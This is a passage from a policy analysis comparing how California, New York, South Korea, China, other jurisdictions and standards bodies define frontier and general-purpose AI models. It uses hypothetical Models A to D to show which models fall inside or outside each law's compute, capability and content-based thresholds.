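The last three closely follow the criteria in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and they favour the existing compute test over a capability test. The review's main purpose is a reason to change that test if leading models can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which a later section discusses. The department could respond by lowering the figure. It could also recommend a test that combines compute and capabilities, since the Assembly committee's analysis says the department may propose criteria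 based on capabilities.

The department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, California would have a reason to keep a threshold that excludes Model A.

The review has limited power to fix the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. "Critical safety incident" isn't one of the three definitions under review, and the department stopped accepting comments on 1 June 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The department can only recommend changes. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 the legislature has to pass an amendment.

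### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. This version resembled SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

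Unlike SB 1047, it also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This looks like an answer to the problem Model B illustrates.

The clause would have covered few student models, mainly large ones made by companies that had already trained a frontier model of their own. At $1 for 10^18 operations, the $5 million threshold corresponds to 5 × 10^24 operations, about 70 times what B's developer used to train it. A developer also had to have spent $100 million in total on frontier models, so a company that had only distilled someone else's model would usually not have been covered.

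Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments replaced the cost tests with California's approach, which defines the model by compute and identifies large developers by revenue above $500 million. They also appear to have removed the separate clause on distilled models. If so, a student model is now covered only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations, which almost none will.

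Removing the cost tests widened the law in one respect, because the law now covers a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations no matter how cheap computing becomes.

New York still sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both states' laws apply only to developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power.

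### Models A and B under the three laws

Models A and B fall outside California's law, B by a wide margin. The costs in this table assume $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds coincide.

| | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.8 × 10^25 | 48% | $48 million |
| Model B, training only | 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.07% | $72,000 |
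| Model B, with the data that A wrote for it | 6.7 × 10^23 | 0.7% | $670,000 |

SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computation behind synthetic data counts, but for B the answer makes no difference.

Model A's developer has revenue above $500 million, but this doesn't bring it under SB 53. The revenue test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers, and a company has to train a frontier model to be either. A rich company therefore has no duties under the law if it trains its models with too little compute for them to count as frontier models, while a start-up with no revenue has some duties if it uses enough compute, even if its model is worse.

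New York's law gives the same results. A would have failed both the compute test and the cost test in the 2025 version, and it fails the compute test in the amended one. B wouldn't have qualified even under the former distillation clause, because its training cost far less than $5 million and its teacher, A, wasn't a frontier model.

The Illinois law probably leaves both models out too, assuming it uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. That is likely, since SB 53 inspired the Illinois law. The threshold would have to be less than half as high to include A. On the same assumption, the law also leaves out Model C and System D, which used about 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^25 operations respectively.

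SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident applies only to frontier models. Model A isn't one, so if it broke into another company's systems, its developer wouldn't have to tell California, whatever the damage. Counting more kinds of events as critical safety incidents wouldn't change this.

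## South Korea's three-part test

South Korea uses the same compute threshold as California, 10^26 FLOP, but adds two conditions, and a developer has special safety duties only if its model meets all three. The rule is part of the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its Enforcement Decree, which supplies figures and procedures that the Act leaves open. The Ministry of Science and ICT also issues notices and guidelines, which rank below the decree. The guidelines aren't binding, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, but they contain the detailed methods and examples.

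### Three classes of AI

The Act regulates three classes of AI, and one product can belong to more than one of them.

| Class | What decides membership | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Kind of output | Tell users in advance, label the output |
| High-impact AI | Field of use and possible effect on people | Tell users in advance, manage risks, explain results, provide human supervision, keep records |
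| High-performance AI | Training compute, how advanced the technology is, and risk | Manage risks throughout the model's life, respond to incidents, report to the ministry |

Generative AI imitates the structure of its input data to produce text, images, sound, video or other output. Models A and B and System D all produce text, so they qualify. Model C arguably does too, if a protein sequence counts as "other output".

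Article 2, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI by its use. The term covers AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of ten listed fields: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, evaluations such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The decree can add more fields.

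The duties fall on developers, who develop AI and provide it to others, and on companies that use a developer's AI to provide products or services. The law firm Cooley points out that these roles don't correspond to the EU's "provider" and "deployer". The duties also apply to foreign companies if their AI affects users in Korea.

### The high-performance test

According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, Article 24 of the decree applies to AI that meets these criteria:

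- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses cutting-edge AI technology;
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, describes the third criterion slightly more broadly, adding effects on life and safety.

A model must meet all three parts of the test. Eichen states this explicitly, and Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) joins the criteria with "and" in the original Korean. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from that November, also explains that the risk factors apply in addition to the compute threshold. A model below 10^26 FLOP is therefore outside the class however dangerous it is. The European Commission could designate such a model individually, but the Korean test gives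 the ministry no way to do so. Some accounts describe the test differently. Cooley mentions only the compute figure, which makes compute alone look sufficient, and Baker Botts wrote that the September 2025 drafts covered systems above that figure "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which suggests a second way to qualify.

The unit has also caused confusion. Eichen, Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and an English translation of the ministry's press release all describe the threshold in operations per second. The decree counts cumulative training operations, so 10^26 must be a total.

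The developer first decides whether its model meets the test. Eichen reports that it must then send the ministry documents on its safety measures within three months of that decision. A developer that decides slowly may therefore gain time, which the EU's two-week deadline doesn't allow because it depends on compute alone. Developers also can't simply ask for a ruling. The Act's procedure for confirming a classification is in Article 33, which is about high-impact AI, according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026).

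The extra criteria also weaken one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is that a developer can apply it before training. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows that the model will be outside the class, but one planning 2 × 10^26 can't be sure that it will be inside, because the developer also has to judge how advanced and how risky the finished model is.

The developer of a model that did qualify would have to report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, a shorter deadline than in New York or California. Eichen's examples of incidents include harmful outputs, exposure of personal data and loss of control, so an incident would not have to cause a death to be reportable.

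### Requiring every criterion at once

Each criterion is reasonable by itself. The first, compute, is fairly easy to measure, the second leaves out models that used a lot of compute to little effect, and the third leaves out models that are unlikely to do much harm. But because a model must meet all three, each added criterion can only narrow the class.

Suppose legislators would want to cover 100 models, and each criterion picks out 90 of them. If the errors are independent, about 73 of the models meet all three criteria (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The number falls to 70 if no two criteria miss the same model, and reaches 90 only if all three miss the same ten.

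In return, the test includes fewer models by mistake. If each criterion wrongly included 20% of harmless models, again independently, all three together would include 0.8%. The ministry probably welcomed this trade-off. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes its approach as "minimum regulation".

A model must meet all three criteria, so a developer can keep it outside the class by ensuring that it fails one. Each criterion is likely to exclude different models. The compute criterion excludes efficient ones. The criterion about advanced technology may exclude a model that was among the best a year ago, even though the release of a better one doesn't make it less useful to a hacker. The risk criterion is open to argument because the impact has to be both widespread and significant, and a developer might say that its safeguards make such an impact unlikely.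 The European Commission generally rejects that argument for systemic-risk models.

The same law requires a foreign company with no office in Korea to appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions: its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or it had at least a million daily users in Korea. Model A's developer has revenue above $500 million, so it might not meet the first condition, but it would meet the second if 2% of that revenue came from AI services. It would then need a representative in Korea without having any of the safety duties for high-performance AI.

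Model A is exempt from those duties because its training compute, 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is less than half the 10^26 threshold. It is among the most capable models available and probably risky enough to qualify otherwise. To reach the threshold, its developer would have had to train it on about 83 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. In Europe, where the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, the same model is in the stricter tier.

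According to Baker Botts, the guidelines accept several ways of measuring compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs. The choice of method could change whether a model close to the threshold meets it, but Model A isn't close. Model B is much further from the threshold, which is the same as California's, and Model C reaches only about 1% of it.

System D is not high-performance AI either, since its fine-tuning adds only 10^21 FLOP to A's total. If A had qualified, D's maker might have taken on safety duties. Eichen lists changes that can make a modifier responsible, including retraining at least a third of the model's parameters. (The article says "retaining", presumably by mistake.) Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every parameter slightly, so D's maker could meet that threshold with 1/48,000 of A's compute. The EU's threshold is a third of the original model's compute, far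 more than D's maker used.

### Has any model met the test?

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the high-performance criteria. It isn't clear whether no model had reached 10^26 FLOP or some had but failed another criterion. The advanced-technology criterion can't be the whole explanation, because some models are always the most advanced of their time.

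As of early December 2026, the ministry doesn't appear to have named any model that meets the test. This is weak evidence that no model does, because developers have released stronger models since January, they make the first assessment themselves, and a filing with the ministry wouldn't necessarily become public. The ministry is also holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in extreme cases such as deaths or human rights violations, so it has had few occasions to contradict a developer's assessment.

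### Criticism and the ministry's answers

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to drop the compute threshold and assess capabilities instead. It objected that DeepSeek-V3 would be free of the safety duties even though it was about as capable as models that would have them. V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, used only about 3% of the threshold compute. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to Model A. CCIA also argued that the threshold would discriminate against American companies. That is harder to accept, because the government thought no model met the test.

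CCIA also objected that the draft applied the threshold to AI *systems* instead of models. Several products built on one model could then each need a risk assessment, even though they shared a training run. CCIA wanted the ministry to exclude fine-tuned versions, review the threshold regularly, and write all three criteria into the decree instead of the guidelines. The ministry kept the compute threshold but seems to have accepted the last request, since Shin & Kim cite the decree for all three criteria.

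ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) also calls the compute threshold blunt, and objects that the Act makes companies report on their procedures when it should assess how their AI performs. In a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply with the Act. The high-performance test probably won't affect many of them, but the duties for generative and high-impact AI could.

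Lee reports that civil-society groups, by contrast, consider the thresholds ineffective and the protection for users inadequate. South Korea's human rights commission, Lee adds, warned that the decree's lack of clarity would leave gaps. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which Lee thinks would mean little to most medium-sized or large companies. The EU's maximum fine for a model's developer is at least several hundred times higher.

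Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry finalised the decree largely as drafted and refused to suspend the duties, but promised flexible enforcement. It also opened a help desk for companies unsure whether the law applies to them. Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that the law passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect. That is a fair defence of an incomplete law, but it doesn't explain why the compute figure should be a strict minimum.

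### System D and high-impact AI

The high-impact AI class has no compute threshold, so it can include System D even though the high-performance class excludes the much more powerful Model A. One of the listed fields is decision-making by public bodies that affects the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service. Deciding who gets a benefit fits this description well.

Under the guidelines, as Eichen explains, a company whose system is in a listed field must also assess whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. For decisions about individuals, it considers how far the decision changes someone's rights and whether the harm can be undone. An office can pay a missed housing benefit later, for example, but that may not help a tenant who has already been evicted. If someone with proper authority genuinely examines the output and makes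 the final decision, the system generally isn't high-impact.

| How people use System D | Is it high-impact AI? |
|---|---|
| A charity offers it to claimants for general advice | Probably not, as no public body uses it to decide anything |
| Benefits staff properly review its recommendations before deciding | Generally not |
| Benefits staff approve almost everything it recommends | Probably |
| It decides claims by itself | Almost certainly |

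The third row is less certain than the guidelines suggest. According to Jie, the government at launch described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said that no service in the country yet qualified. A benefits office could argue that its staff still make the decisions, even if they rarely disagree with D.

D's maker must complete and document this assessment before deployment. It can ask the ministry for confirmation, which normally takes 30 days and can take 60, but the ministry's answer doesn't bind a court. If D is high-impact, its maker also counts as a developer, because the guidelines define developers to include companies that use a general-purpose model to build a high-impact system. This partly addresses CCIA's fear that makers of general-purpose models would be responsible for uses they never intended.

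Companies were still asking for clearer criteria in July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a possible gap for AI that a company builds and uses itself, as reported in 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026). A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could say that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor a company providing AI services. It might then not even tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang doesn't endorse this reading but wants the law to rule it out.

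Eichen reads the notice duty more broadly, as applying whenever a company uses a high-impact system to provide a service, which would include the bank's loans. That reading better fits the purpose of the class, since a rejected applicant is affected in the same way whoever built the AI. But the Act's definitions depend on the word "provide", and a benefits office that built its own version of D could make the same argument as the bank.

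Any clarification will probably come through an amendment to the AI Basic Act. On 6 November 2026, the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

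## China and other countries that define AI by what it produces

South Korea classifies products as generative AI by their output, without applying the country's compute threshold. China's main rule for chatbots and image generators works similarly. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, have no compute threshold, no revenue test and no requirement that a model be good at many tasks.

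### What the Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) define generative AI technology, in AGORA's translation, as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The Measures apply only when someone uses this technology to offer a content-generating service to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably include blocking it.

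The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption is clearer than the EU's exclusion for research models. A model that a company uses only internally is exempt, however capable it is and however long the company uses it.

The rules are less clear when a developer sells access only to other businesses. A provider can supply generative AI through an API, but the rules still cover only services for the public. If the customers build public chatbots, the regulator could reasonably argue that the developer serves the public through them. That argument is much weaker if the customer is a bank whose staff use the model to draft memos.

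Providers' duties mostly concern content and data. Providers must exclude prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion, and take steps to prevent discrimination. When they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The Measures don't require anyone to test whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or help make a weapon.

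### Filing a model and registering an app

Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text requires one only for this narrower group, which it doesn't define. A general chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people easily qualifies, but a tool that removes the background from photographs probably doesn't.

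The procedure depends on whose model the company uses. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, sets out the steps for filing a model. The company assesses its own model, then gives the provincial internet office a security assessment report, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation and one without, so officials can see how the model behaves with less filtering. The provincial office tests the model and passes successful applications to the national regulator, which reviews them again and issues a filing number. If the model fails, the company has to revise its papers or adjust the model and resubmit.

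If a company's public app directly calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company can register the app instead of filing. Local offices handle registration, which doesn't require a security assessment report. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator, lists totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 and 481 at the end of February. Filings grew by 56% in those eight months, and registrations almost doubled. The totals are a poor guide to how many powerful models China has, because even a small model needs a filing if its service can influence public opinion.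 The latest batch includes three services that run on mobile phones.

### Models B and C and System D in China

| | How people use it | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | As a public chatbot | Yes | Filing |
| Model B | Only inside its developer's business | No | None |
| Model C | In drug companies' laboratories | Probably not | None |
| System D | Claimants ask it questions | Yes | Registration, filing or possibly neither |
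| System D | Only benefits staff use it | Probably not | None |

In China, it makes no difference that Model B's low training compute put it outside the American definitions and below the EU's indicative threshold. A public chatbot built on B needs the same filing as one built on A. Distillation could cause a problem for B's developer, because providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. If A's terms forbid other companies to train on its outputs, the regulator might question whether B's training data came from a lawful source, although the Measures don't mention distillation.

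Model C produces protein sequences, which might count as "other content" under the Measures' open-ended list. But drug companies using C under contract would hardly count as the public. Even if C's developer offered it to everyone through a website, the developer probably wouldn't have to file, because a protein sequence is unlikely to sway public opinion.

System D is the hardest to classify. If its maker had used only a system prompt and a database, D would be directly calling Model A, and registration would be enough, provided that A's developer had filed A in China. But D's maker fine-tuned A, which changed its weights. The regulator might still regard D as an app that calls A, or it might treat the modified copy as a new model that needs its own filing. The Guangzhou guide has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to decide between the two. D's maker could also argue that an assistant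 confined to housing benefit has no capacity for social mobilisation and so needs neither filing nor registration, though the ordinary content duties would still apply.

### Labelling rules and the promised AI law

Since 1 September 2025 China has also had detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) shows that the rules take their scope from earlier regulations, including the Interim Measures, so they don't change which models need a filing. They define AI-generated content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information generated or synthesised with AI. Providers must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with a code or name that identifies the provider. Many services must also add a label that people can see or hear.

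The main change is that companies can now have duties even if they don't generate anything. A platform where people post videos must check each video's metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user says that AI made the video, it must tell viewers that the video may be AI-generated. If it has neither a label nor a user's statement but detects traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected. App stores must ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI services and, if so, check their labelling materials.

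A broader law may follow. On 31 July 2026 the national planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026) and repeated the promise on 3 November. 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reports that the agency also wants safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, transition periods for new rules, and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under supervision. It wants developers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities.

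The agency's statement didn't define the AI that the law would cover. China has no single national AI law yet, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and the Interim Measures still apply. Standards for the whole life cycle could eventually cover development and internal use, which the Measures leave out.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Many other governments also define AI by its output. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including the EU, Japan, India and Brazil. This criterion excluded China and the United States. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They accepted only legal and policy texts, not summaries or news reports, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

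The researchers counted definitions of general-purpose AI and of narrower classes such as generative AI, but not definitions of AI as a whole. They checked each definition against six features: large scale, ability to do various tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high impact because of reach and risk.

| Survey result | Number |
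|---|---|
| Laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in scope | 101 |
| Of these, texts that define general-purpose AI or something similar | 42 |
| Definitions in those texts | 52 |
| Definitions that mention training on vast unlabelled data | 22 |
| Definitions of generative AI with none of the six features | 18 |
| Binding texts | 20 |
| Binding texts that contain a definition | 5 |

More than a third of the definitions identify generative AI by what it produces and include nothing about scale, generality or capability. Just over two thirds of all 52 have no criterion for whether a model can perform a variety of tasks. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with at least one definition, fifteen rely entirely on written descriptions, types of content or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use measures such as training compute.

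These results arise partly because the researchers counted generative AI as a kind of general-purpose AI. To test the effect of this choice, they removed the twelve texts that qualified only through a definition of generative AI that had none of the six features. Their main findings about where duties fall held and became slightly stronger.

Three quarters of the binding texts impose duties without defining the class of AI involved. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments define general-purpose AI most precisely where the definition has the least legal effect. That is a fair description, but a missing definition isn't always a defect. A 2026 resolution from Brazil's electoral court puts duties on people who distribute synthetic campaign material. To apply it, a judge has to decide whether a campaign video is synthetic, which doesn't depend on how general the model was. A missing definition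 causes more trouble when a rule requires developers to test a particular class of models, because they can't tell which models to test.

### Australia and Brazil

Australia's binding definition comes from online safety law. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) aims to limit child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material and other seriously harmful content. It has applied since December 2024 to websites, apps and other internet services, wherever they are based, as far as they serve people in Australia. (Its category of "general purpose" services has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. It consists mostly of web browsers and ordinary information websites.)

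Generative AI services can have extra duties if they lack controls to reduce the risk of generating high-impact material, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Industry standards to tackle worst-of-the-worst online content a key step closer* (2024). Safeguards can exempt a service from these duties, though they generally can't take a model out of the EU's systemic-risk tier. A chatbot built on Model A could avoid the duties if it had good controls, while a crude image generator without controls would be subject to them. This approach makes sense for a rule about harmful pictures, where the danger depends on what users can obtain. It would be riskier in a rule about stolen model weights, because a thief could remove the controls.

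Schwab and colleagues say the standard binds the supplier of an internet service, not the supplier of a model. One company can supply both, however. The standard's "enterprise" category includes services that provide pre-trained models for business customers to build into their own products.

Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 is an administrative rule from the National Council of Justice about how courts use AI. Schwab and colleagues found that neither of the two Brazilian definitions in their survey targets the model layer. The resolution requires courts that adopt AI to assess its risks. If a court bought an assistant built on Model A, the court would have to assess the risks of using it, but the resolution would not require Model A's developer to do so. The council can give orders to courts much more easily than to a foreign AI company, though a court may know little about how the model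 was trained.

### Where content-based definitions fail and where they work

China's definition of generative AI covers both Model A and an app that turns photographs of cats into cartoons. China reduces this over-inclusion by requiring filings only from services that could influence public opinion, but that condition also has little to do with capability. A highly capable coding model that serves only business customers may not need the filing that a much weaker political chatbot needs.

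Content-based definitions can also miss general models that do something other than produce content for people. An agent built on Model A might move files, place orders or operate a company's accounts. It probably writes commands as text, but its customers pay for a completed task, so a regulator would have to read "other content" broadly to cover it. The same problem arises with models that sort job applications, plan delivery routes or, like Model C, design molecules. The EU's language-and-image criterion would miss some of these systems too, though that criterion isn't conclusive.

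China covers part of this gap with separate rules from 2022. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain that these rules apply to algorithms that rank, filter or make scheduling decisions when a service uses them to push information to its users. The rules therefore cover a video app's recommendations, but probably not a company's ranking of job applicants for its own managers.

Even when the definition includes a powerful model, duties about content may not address what makes the model dangerous. A provider could correctly label every output as AI-generated and still sell a model that is very good at hacking, and the labels would not stop malicious programs written by the model from working.

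The best argument for these definitions is that a regulator can apply them just by opening an app. They also don't become outdated when developers learn to train models with less compute, and developers can't avoid them by distilling a model. Yu Yonghe, who heads a bureau at China's internet regulator, makes a similar argument for labelling in an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu argues that labels turn questions about what AI made, and who used it, into rules that work in practice.

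The definitions also suit harms that come from the content itself. A deepfake, a realistic fake picture, recording or video of a real person, can ruin someone's reputation whether it came from a leading model or a small one on a laptop. Someone who makes a deepfake at home with a downloaded model isn't offering a service to the public, so the Interim Measures don't apply to them. The labelling rules can still apply when they post it. But if they have removed the hidden label and don't admit to using AI, the platform has to detect the fake itself, and the rules then only require it to mark the post as suspected AI-generated content.

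## Definitions in technical standards

Legislators often borrow their definitions from technical standards, documents in which experts agree on terms, methods or requirements. Most standards are voluntary, but they can affect what a law covers, because a court interpreting a borrowed term may look at where it came from. The EU's definition of an "AI system", for example, closely follows one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Sun and colleagues traced most of the official definitions they reviewed to the OECD and, before that, to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD, in turn, revised its definition partly to match laws that the EU and others were drafting.

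In the EU, if a company follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. This helps the company show that it has met its duties, but it doesn't determine whether the company has those duties.

### ISO/IEC 22989 and its draft amendment

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish the main vocabulary for AI, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes in June 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and their members had to withdraw any conflicting national standards by the end of that year.

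The vocabulary defines "general AI" as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". This is close to the EU's test for a general-purpose AI model, but it describes systems instead of models. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range or what performance is satisfactory. The vocabulary also treats "general AI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms, although it includes a note that many people use the latter for a system that can do everything a human can. A law that borrowed the definition would cover ordinary chatbots, but many readers would assume it covered only human-level AI.

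The 2022 text defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, such as a process or a set of data. This definition fits a weather model well but a chatbot's language model less well, since it's hard to say what the language model represents after its developer has fine-tuned it to be helpful.

A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC (2025), adds several missing terms. It defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", which doesn't help anyone decide which parts of a system belong to the model. More usefully, it defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains".

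Under the draft amendment, a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. This would settle the argument about whether Model C, the protein designer, is too specialised, so C would probably be a foundation model. A and B would be too, because the definition has no compute threshold. The draft mentions a "large amount of data" and, for large language models, a "large number of parameters", but gives no figure for either.

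Such a broad definition does little harm in a vocabulary, because nobody has duties under it. If a legislature required safety testing for every model that fits it, thousands of small models might need testing. The wording could still change. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) lists a publication date of March 2027 for the European version.

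The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, lists another ISO/IEC project, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, among the standards under development. An agreed list of capabilities might eventually help regulators count tasks when applying the phrase "a wide range", though someone would still have to decide how many tasks are enough.

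### The OECD's definition and memorandum

The OECD currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system's objectives can be "explicit or implicit", whereas ISO/IEC 22989 refers to objectives that humans have defined. The OECD's definition covers both spam filters and ChatGPT, so it doesn't distinguish general-purpose AI from other AI.

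In a 2024 memorandum explaining the definition, the OECD describes a model as a "core component" of a system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. It adds that developers change a model's parameters while building it and usually leave them fixed after deployment.

Sun and colleagues show that the OECD has changed how it uses "model". In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, and a separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and put the model where the operational logic had been, but still called it a representation in the text. The 2024 memorandum uses both meanings and a few more. The OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

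This vagueness is tolerable in a document that, as the OECD says, deliberately leaves liability aside. It causes more trouble in the EU's AI Act, which gives makers of models different duties from makers of systems but doesn't define "AI model". If a model is anything that turns inputs into outputs, a whole chatbot might qualify, including its filters and database.

### NIST's documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a risk management framework in 2023 with a definition of an AI system adapted from the OECD and ISO/IEC. For newer terms, NIST relied on Executive Order 14110. Its 2024 profile on generative AI uses the order's definition of the term, which covers models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. Like South Korea's very similar definition, this one depends on a model's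 output and doesn't test for generality.

NIST's 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models takes that term, along with its rough minimum number of parameters, from Executive Order 14110. President Trump has since revoked the order, so the definition that the guidance repeats no longer has legal force.

| Document | Closest term | Does it define generality? | Does it give a measurable test? |
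|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | General AI | Yes, in words, for systems | No |
| Draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 | Foundation model | Yes, in words, even within one field | No |
| OECD definition and memorandum | AI system, AI model | No | No |
| NIST profile on generative AI | Generative AI | No | No |
| NIST draft on dual-use models | Dual-use foundation model | Yes, in the revoked order's words | Only a rough number of parameters |

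A regulator looking for a compute threshold or a benchmark score won't find one in any of these documents.

### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, is the most thorough attempt to settle the boundary between AI models and AI systems. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that used a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" close to "AI model" or "AI system". The search returned 896 papers, of which 37 met their criteria. They also went through government, standards and policy documents by hand, mainly from the EU, the United States and China.

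The researchers found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which simply described a model as part of a system. The academic search covered only papers in English. ISO's standards are behind a paywall, so they usually had to rely on previews and excerpts in other sources.

The proposed boundary between a model and the rest of the system starts from the OECD's remark about when developers change a model's parameters. Under this proposal, an item belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The proposal also counts the architecture as part of the model, because the parameters are useless without instructions for combining them.

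| Item | Where the proposal puts it |
|---|---|
| Adapter (a small set of extra trained weights attached to a frozen model) | Model |
| System prompt | System |
| Database that the product consults | System |
| Tools that an agent can use | System, with some doubt |
| Filter made of fixed rules | System |
| Filter trained on examples | Unclear |

The paper counts the mechanism for using tools as part of the system but leaves open whether the tools themselves are. For instance, an agent might book flights through an airline's website, which the agent's maker does not control. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC plans a second amendment to its vocabulary to cover agents, which may help clarify this.

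The paper is inconsistent about trained filters. In its tables, a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but its discussion of EU law treats all filters as part of the system. The two positions could be reconciled using another of its rules, under which trained parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single result and can't do so separately. An adapter does nothing without the model it modifies, so it is part of that model. A trained filter can usually check text from any source, so it is better understood as a second, smaller model within the same system.

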